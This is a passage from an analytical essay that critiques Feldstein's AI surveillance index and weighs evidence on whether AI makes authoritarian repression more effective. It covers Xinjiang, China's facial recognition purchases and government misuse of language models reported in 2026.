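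The undercount affects Feldstein's broader claim, that regime type is a poor predictor of AI surveillance, less than it affects the headline figures. If the true rates are equal, the claim holds. Only a much larger undercount would overturn it. With ten missing closed autocracies, for example, their rate would be 74 percent. The data can't support the idea that liberal democracies are keener on AI surveillance than dictatorships.

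### How fast was AI surveillance spreading?

Feldstein's first key finding in 2019 was that AI surveillance was spreading faster than experts had realised. His index covered only one point in time, so to measure the spread he compared his results with an earlier count by Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political rights and internet freedom. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) found Chinese companies supplying such technology in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein put the number at 47 of the same 65.

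Shahbaz counted places where Chinese companies combined AI with facial recognition to identify threats to "public order". Feldstein also included safe cities and smart policing, and he used some sources that were several years old. Kenya is one of his 47 countries, but Huawei's cameras were already running in Nairobi in 2015. Some of the apparent rise between the two counts must come from Feldstein's broader definition.

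The figure of 47 also looks like a mistake. The appendix contains 47 countries that Freedom House had assessed, so Feldstein seems to have counted all of them, whoever their suppliers were. Five of them (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea) have no Chinese company listed, which leaves 42. The full appendix supports this correction, because it has 12 countries with no Chinese company listed, and that matches the difference between the 75 countries in the index and the 63 with Chinese technology. The web version of the paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) still gives 47.

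The 2022 update is better evidence of growth, since Feldstein produced both sets of figures. The new social media category might explain part of the rise from 75 countries to 97, but not the increases of 14 countries for facial recognition and 17 for smart policing. Still, some of the additions could be older systems that his team missed the first time. Feldstein wrote that it was "nearly impossible" to determine in which year particular systems were in use.

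The supplier figures are also easy to misread. Feldstein's 2022 report says that over 80 countries use Chinese surveillance technology, a number he took from a 2020 working paper by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens. Because it isn't a new count from his index, it doesn't show a rise from the index's earlier figure of 63.

### The Belt and Road and military spending

Feldstein's 2019 paper describes one important number in two ways. In the summary, he writes that 36 of the 63 countries with Chinese AI surveillance technology have joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Later he writes that 36 of the 86 Belt and Road countries have AI surveillance, without specifying who supplied it.

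The two readings of the number lead to different conclusions about China's influence. If the 36 are countries with Chinese technology, then 42 percent of Belt and Road countries have it, compared with 30 percent of other countries (27 of 90). That would fit the idea that joining the initiative helps Chinese companies sell surveillance. If the 36 are countries with AI surveillance from any supplier, the rate is 42 percent inside the initiative and 43 percent outside it (39 of 90), so membership makes no visible difference to whether a country has AI surveillance. These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume that all 86 members are among the 176 countries.

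Both descriptions could be true only if every Belt and Road country with AI surveillance had bought some of it from China. Qatar seems to be an exception, since its listed suppliers are the British company BAE and the French company Orange, so the summary's version is probably right. But a gap between 42 and 30 percent doesn't show that the initiative caused the sales, because China may have recruited countries that were already good customers.

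Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, gives a more careful account of who buys from China, finding that countries are more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology if they are strategically important to China or have high crime rates. Crime is a more direct motive for buying police cameras than military spending is.

The strong link between military spending and AI surveillance may partly reflect countries' size and wealth. Among the 50 biggest military spenders, 80 percent have AI surveillance, compared with 28 percent (35 countries) of the other 126. Feldstein ranked countries by total spending, so a country can rank high simply because it is large or rich. Rich countries can more easily afford AI surveillance. Because the index's entries are yes-or-no, a country with hundreds of cities also has hundreds of chances to be marked "yes",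 and it has more journalists to report on the surveillance.

Feldstein partly recognises that big military spenders tend to have greater economic and technological capacity, and he suggests that future researchers look at spending on internal security. Another simple improvement would be to measure military spending as a share of the economy and compare countries of similar size and income. Until someone does that, it is hard to tell whether military spending is related to a government's attitude to surveillance.

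### The IPVM critique

IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication, did the most detailed outside check of the index. Feldstein had put his sources in an open online library, so IPVM could look up the evidence for individual entries. It published the results and his replies in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*.

The library included three case studies by the Swedish camera company Axis, two from 2009 on China and South Korea and one from 2013 on Argentina. All three described basic network cameras, and Axis had supplied no AI for any of them. The 2009 documents also predate 2012, the earliest date Feldstein's paper allows. Feldstein thanked IPVM, agreed that he should not have included the Axis products, and said he had updated the index. The PDF of the paper on Carnegie's site still lists Axis as a key company in all three countries.

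IPVM also questioned the evidence for Canada. One source was about sensors that the city of Markham used to detect water leaks, and another was about shopping malls testing facial recognition. Feldstein removed the mall example because a private developer ran it. He explained that Markham had never counted towards the index, because a "smart city" project also needed a "safe city" tag to qualify, and he renamed the tag to make this clearer. His defence on Markham is convincing, since the index gives Canada no tick for safe cities.

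IPVM also argued that the index misses much real AI surveillance. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, was selling AI cameras in virtually every country, and an American website offered the same facial recognition model that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang. Feldstein replied that he wanted to document government use at scale. He wrote that a few standalone cameras in a police department reveal little, but a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to a command centre are "a much different story".

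This distinction is sensible but hard to reconcile with the index. The 2019 paper explicitly doesn't separate heavy users from light ones, and it sets no minimum number of cameras. Readers can't tell what threshold Feldstein applied, if any, and if he applied none, IPVM is right that many more countries should be on the list. A strict yes-or-no index would eventually include nearly every country as AI cameras became cheap, and would then be useless for comparing them.

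The "key companies" column is probably the weakest part of the index. The China entry names only foreign companies, including Axis and IBM, although it begins with "Mult", which presumably stands for multiple Chinese suppliers. It omits Megvii and SenseTime, two of China's leading facial recognition companies. For the United States, IPVM found that the evidence for Pelco was a press release about a partnership and a dubious market report, while BriefCam, whose AI software was the most common among American police departments, wasn't listed. IPVM also made at least one mistake, writing that the index doesn't list Panasonic anywhere when the appendix lists it under Thailand.

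Feldstein said he wanted to keep the company names but also to be accurate about who supplies what. IPVM sympathised, saying even its own staff would find it hard to name the key companies in more than 70 countries.

These errors matter most for the ranking of suppliers. The index lists Huawei in 50 countries, and Feldstein wrote that no other company comes close. Hikvision was only one country ahead of NEC. IPVM attributes much of this to publicity, because Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better than their competitors. IBM had cancelled its video analytics programme in spring 2019, before the paper came out. Feldstein had warned that Huawei might have an incentive to advertise its capabilities, but he didn't adjust the ranking for it. If IPVM is right about Hikvision, Huawei's lead over other Chinese companies is much smaller than in the index, and Chinese technology is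 present in more than the 63 countries listed.

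## Does AI make repression more effective?

Before he published the surveillance index, Feldstein argued in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, a January 2019 article in the Journal of Democracy, that AI helps repressive governments. He called facial recognition and programs that search social media for opposition activity a "game-changer" for authoritarian rulers. Most of his opening examples were plans. An auxiliary police force in Malaysia had agreed to equip its officers with facial recognition from the Chinese company Yitu. Singapore wanted to put the technology on every public lamppost. Zimbabwe had reportedly signed a deal with another Chinese company, CloudWalk, to build a national image database.

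In the same article he wrote that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian governments. By September 2019 he had softened this to "a major driver", and he noted that Chinese companies were exporting surveillance technology to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian markets. His account of how AI serves rulers has changed much less.

### How AI could help a ruler

Following people, listening to their calls and reading their messages used to take a large staff. In his 2019 index paper, Feldstein argues that AI can automate much of this work, so a government can watch more people for less money.

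Automating surveillance might also make a dictator safer, because he would depend less on soldiers and police. They have interests of their own and can overthrow him, which political scientists treat as a principal-agent problem. Feldstein's working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019) lists this reduced dependence among AI's advantages for autocrats, and adds that AI is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime.

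Feldstein thinks constant monitoring can also have a substantial chilling effect, making people censor themselves even without physical violence. Human agents get tired and can watch only a few people at once, but software can monitor many people continuously, so citizens never know whether a program is scanning their posts or tracking their movements.

The loyalty argument is the hardest to accept as it stands, because someone still has to make the arrests and face the crowds. Automation may also concentrate power in the people who run the system, since one administrator might be able to search the records of a whole country, including those of the ruler's allies. The ruler would then depend on fewer people but have to trust them more.

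A more convincing version of the argument is that rulers can use AI to watch their own officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe them, and that AI is closing this gap in oversight. Governments can now merge staff records once kept in separate systems and use them to find and punish disloyal officials at scale. Rulers still need officials, but this makes it much riskier for officials to leak information or stall.

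### From data to detention in Xinjiang

Feldstein's main example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region he treats as a glimpse of the "frontiers of repression". Rød questioned his choice to give AI and big data a separate chapter in the book.

The platform pools data, its algorithms flag people, and the police detain them for questioning. According to the index paper, which draws on Human Rights Watch, the platform collects camera footage, bank and legal records, scans of identity cards and licence plates at checkpoints, and compulsory DNA samples from residents aged 12 to 65.

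AI is used in the middle of this process, where it replaces analysts who would otherwise compare millions of records by hand. This fits Feldstein's point about cost, but it fits the loyalty argument much less well, because the checkpoints and detentions both need large numbers of police. Xinjiang also doesn't show that fear can control people without violence, since anyone who fears the cameras there has good reason to fear detention too.

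It is also hard to say how much the AI adds. China introduced the platform as part of a wider crackdown, so we can't compare the region with a similar one that had the police but not the software. Feldstein acknowledged in his 2022 report that repressing an entire region this way was still "an extreme case".

Russia may be a better guide to what other governments could do. The Signal (2023), introducing an interview with Feldstein, reports that Russian authorities first used facial recognition to identify and detain people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began using it to intercept protesters beforehand. This changes what the police can do, because stopping a few hundred people on their way to a protest is much easier than dispersing a crowd.

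### Feldstein's position in 2026

In their September 2026 essay, Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Security forces can use it to sift personal messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than they could by hand. As costs fall, these tools are spreading to weaker states, a trend Feldstein and Joshi call the "democratization" of repression.

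They also argue that the same technologies help citizens organise and expose corruption. Their examples are Hungary, where new channels outside state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. These examples are weak evidence about AI, because the essay credits the protesters' smartphones and social media accounts, which activists had long before the current AI models. The cases show that digital technology can still help the opposition, but AI itself could mostly help governments.

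### Is AI behind the rise in repression?

Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the recent rise in digital repression. The repression index can't show this, because none of its eight ratings is about AI. AI could plausibly affect some of them, such as social media monitoring and government disinformation. But a government doesn't need AI to shut down the internet or arrest someone for a post.

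The authoritarian states they name as examples of intensified repression don't help much either. These include North Korea and Turkmenistan, neither of which was in the 2019 surveillance index. Both governments may have acquired AI secretly or more recently, but a reader can't tell from the scores.

Feldstein could use his data for a rough test by comparing countries that entered the surveillance index between 2019 and 2022 with countries that stayed out of it, and checking whether repression later rose more in the first group. Even a clear difference might not mean that the technology caused the rise, because a government planning a crackdown might buy the technology for that purpose.

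The claim is also in tension with his 2023 warning against treating the supply of technology as the cause of repression. He could partly reconcile the two by arguing that domestic politics explains why China represses more than Norway does, while cheaper AI explains why repression has risen in many countries at once. He would still have to give up part of the 2023 argument, because cheaper AI is a supply-side explanation.

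Feldstein and Joshi's account of the starting point is also questionable. They write that in 2021 AI was "used primarily by a small number of repressive states", but Feldstein had found AI surveillance in 75 countries in 2019, more than half of them democracies.

The index records whether governments possess AI surveillance technology, so treating its figures as evidence of repressive use is the most charitable reading. In 2019, Feldstein named only China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as examples of autocracies exploiting AI for mass surveillance. He said other governments with poor human rights records used it in more limited ways. Three years later, he wrote that significant abuse in many weak democracies and hybrid regimes either hadn't emerged or hadn't been documented.

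Even on this reading, "a small number" may be too low. The 2019 paper reports that police in Baltimore used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters, and the 2022 report says that the Indian authorities used it to track down protesters. Nobody has counted how many governments were using AI for repression in 2021, so the size of the change since then is unknown.

### Systems that disappoint

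A government can also buy AI surveillance and get little from it. In 2022 Feldstein wrote that the technology had yet to meet expectations in many countries, perhaps because those countries lacked expertise or because their systems didn't work together. Lahore, in the Pakistani province of Punjab, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016 as part of a safe city project, but total crime in Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A smart city project in Kenya had made little progress after thirteen years.

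The Lahore example is weaker than it looks. Punjab is far larger than Lahore, so crime could have fallen in the city and risen elsewhere in the province. Crime might also have risen faster without the cameras. Most importantly, crime is the wrong measure of repression, because a camera network that fails to catch thieves could still identify the organisers of a protest.

The same problem affects Feldstein's evidence from the Philippines. People he interviewed there described the government's Chinese surveillance technology as largely "security theater", which was meant to intimidate but had no real effect on public safety. If it does intimidate people, it produces the self-censorship that Feldstein described in 2019. The interviews show that the system was a poor way to fight crime, but not whether it made anyone afraid to criticise the government.

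Feldstein also quotes Greitens, who wrote that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent". With so little evidence, sceptics who say the platforms fail have no better basis for their claim than alarmed commentators who say they work.

Facial recognition was already improving quickly in the 2010s. Feldstein's 2019 paper reports that in US government tests of 127 algorithms, the failure rate fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Yet an independent report on the Metropolitan Police in London found an error rate of 81 percent. Feldstein attributes the gap to operating conditions, because the software does very well in ideal conditions and much worse with bad weather or blurred images. Old failures in the field are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, but laboratory scores overstate how well they work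 in practice.

### The calibration dilemma

Some of AI's problems might remain however good the software gets. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one harms fewer innocent people but lets more opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

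The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and a system flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 organisers and almost 100,000 other people. If the police raise the threshold so that the system flags 70 percent of the organisers and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it will still flag about 10,000 other people and will miss 300 organisers.

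Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens adapt, for example by wearing masks or using coded language, and that local officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by. They say that China therefore goes through cycles of tight control followed by abrupt loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is the end of the zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation.

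The backlash against China's lockdowns is a poor example of a problem with AI. The protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, and China's leaders were also under economic strain. A government that enforced the same lockdowns with paper passes could have faced the same backlash.

The general argument is better, but it shows less than the article's title suggests. Secret police who rely on informers also have to decide how much suspicion is enough, and AI makes that choice easier if it is more accurate than they are, because it reduces both kinds of error at once. A government can also respond to a flag by watching someone more closely, which causes much less backlash than an arrest. And some governments don't seem to mind harming innocent people. The authorities in Xinjiang have been willing to harm a great many, so the dilemma probably constrains them less than it would a ruler who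 needs to win elections.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It links 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to government purchasing records, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial recognition companies.

Local police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative area, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Places with more unrest therefore end up with more AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest.

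To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which the police can't control and which affects whether unrest breaks out, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. If AI suppresses unrest, weather that normally encourages it should have less effect where the police already have a lot of AI.

The study found that in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. High-resolution cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, but cameras and AI together reduced the effect of the weather by more than half.

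Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect when other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought AI. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that places with more AI just have better local governments. They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is unusually direct support for Feldstein's claim that AI replaces some security staff, although the police evidently still needed people to analyse the results.

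Some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain the study's result, because the AI purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the researchers control for population. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of AI went with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, so AI seems to dampen surges of unrest much more than it lowers the everyday level. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

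It is also unclear why AI had this effect. The police might have used it to find the organisers, or people might have stayed at home because they thought the police could. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) cites Feldstein's observation that security agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are, and suggests that this could partly explain the result. The finding on cameras counts against the simplest version of this idea, because a visible camera should frighten people whether or not it uses AI. But if bluff plays a part, the effect could fade as people learn what the systems can't do. Anastasopoulos and Lian urge activists to challenge this "panopticon bluff".

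The study also bears on the argument about supply and demand, because it found companies that won police contracts after local unrest were about three times as likely to start exporting. If that is right, repression inside China helps produce the surveillance technology that other governments buy. The export result is less secure than the result on unrest, which doesn't use Feldstein's source library. Beraja and colleagues identified many of the exports from that library, and IPVM found errors in it.

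### Language models as intelligence analysts

Facial recognition was the main worry in 2019. By 2026 governments were also using commercial language models, which can read, summarise and translate text and write software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the American company found on its own service, including surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. According to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), the state-sponsored surveillance cases came from China, Iran and west Africa, and Anthropic disrupted them between January and July.

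Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports that a Chinese intelligence office responsible for religious affairs had replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Sabin also reports that a consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile phone companies' data.

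The Mali case is the best support so far for Feldstein and Joshi's claim that AI is reaching weaker states. A language model can do some of the analysis that countries such as Uganda and Bangladesh lack trained people to do. If it does this well enough, low state capacity will protect people in poor countries much less than it used to.

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen reach a similar conclusion about governments that pursue critics abroad. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises their commentary as saying that this work used to require language skills, trained analysts and software engineers, and that AI can now replace part of that labour. A few employees can supervise a model that repeatedly compiles surveillance reports from public posts,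 databases and websites.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This is close to Feldstein's older view that rulers use technology to pursue aims they already have. But lower costs can matter a great deal even if those aims stay the same, because a government that could once afford to investigate only prominent dissidents may start investigating their friends and relatives.

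These cases show how much work the models did but reveal very little about what happened to the people under surveillance. Even a large number of investigations can be inaccurate, and a model that writes thousands of reports can make false accusations faster than anyone can check them. Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's report doesn't show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. The report covers what one company could detect over a short period, and some of its attributions are uncertain.

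Banning the users doesn't necessarily stop them. Klein said some had moved to open-source models, which people can run on their own computers, and Mali's government ended up running its system locally on other companies' models. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so withholding only the newest systems would not have prevented them.
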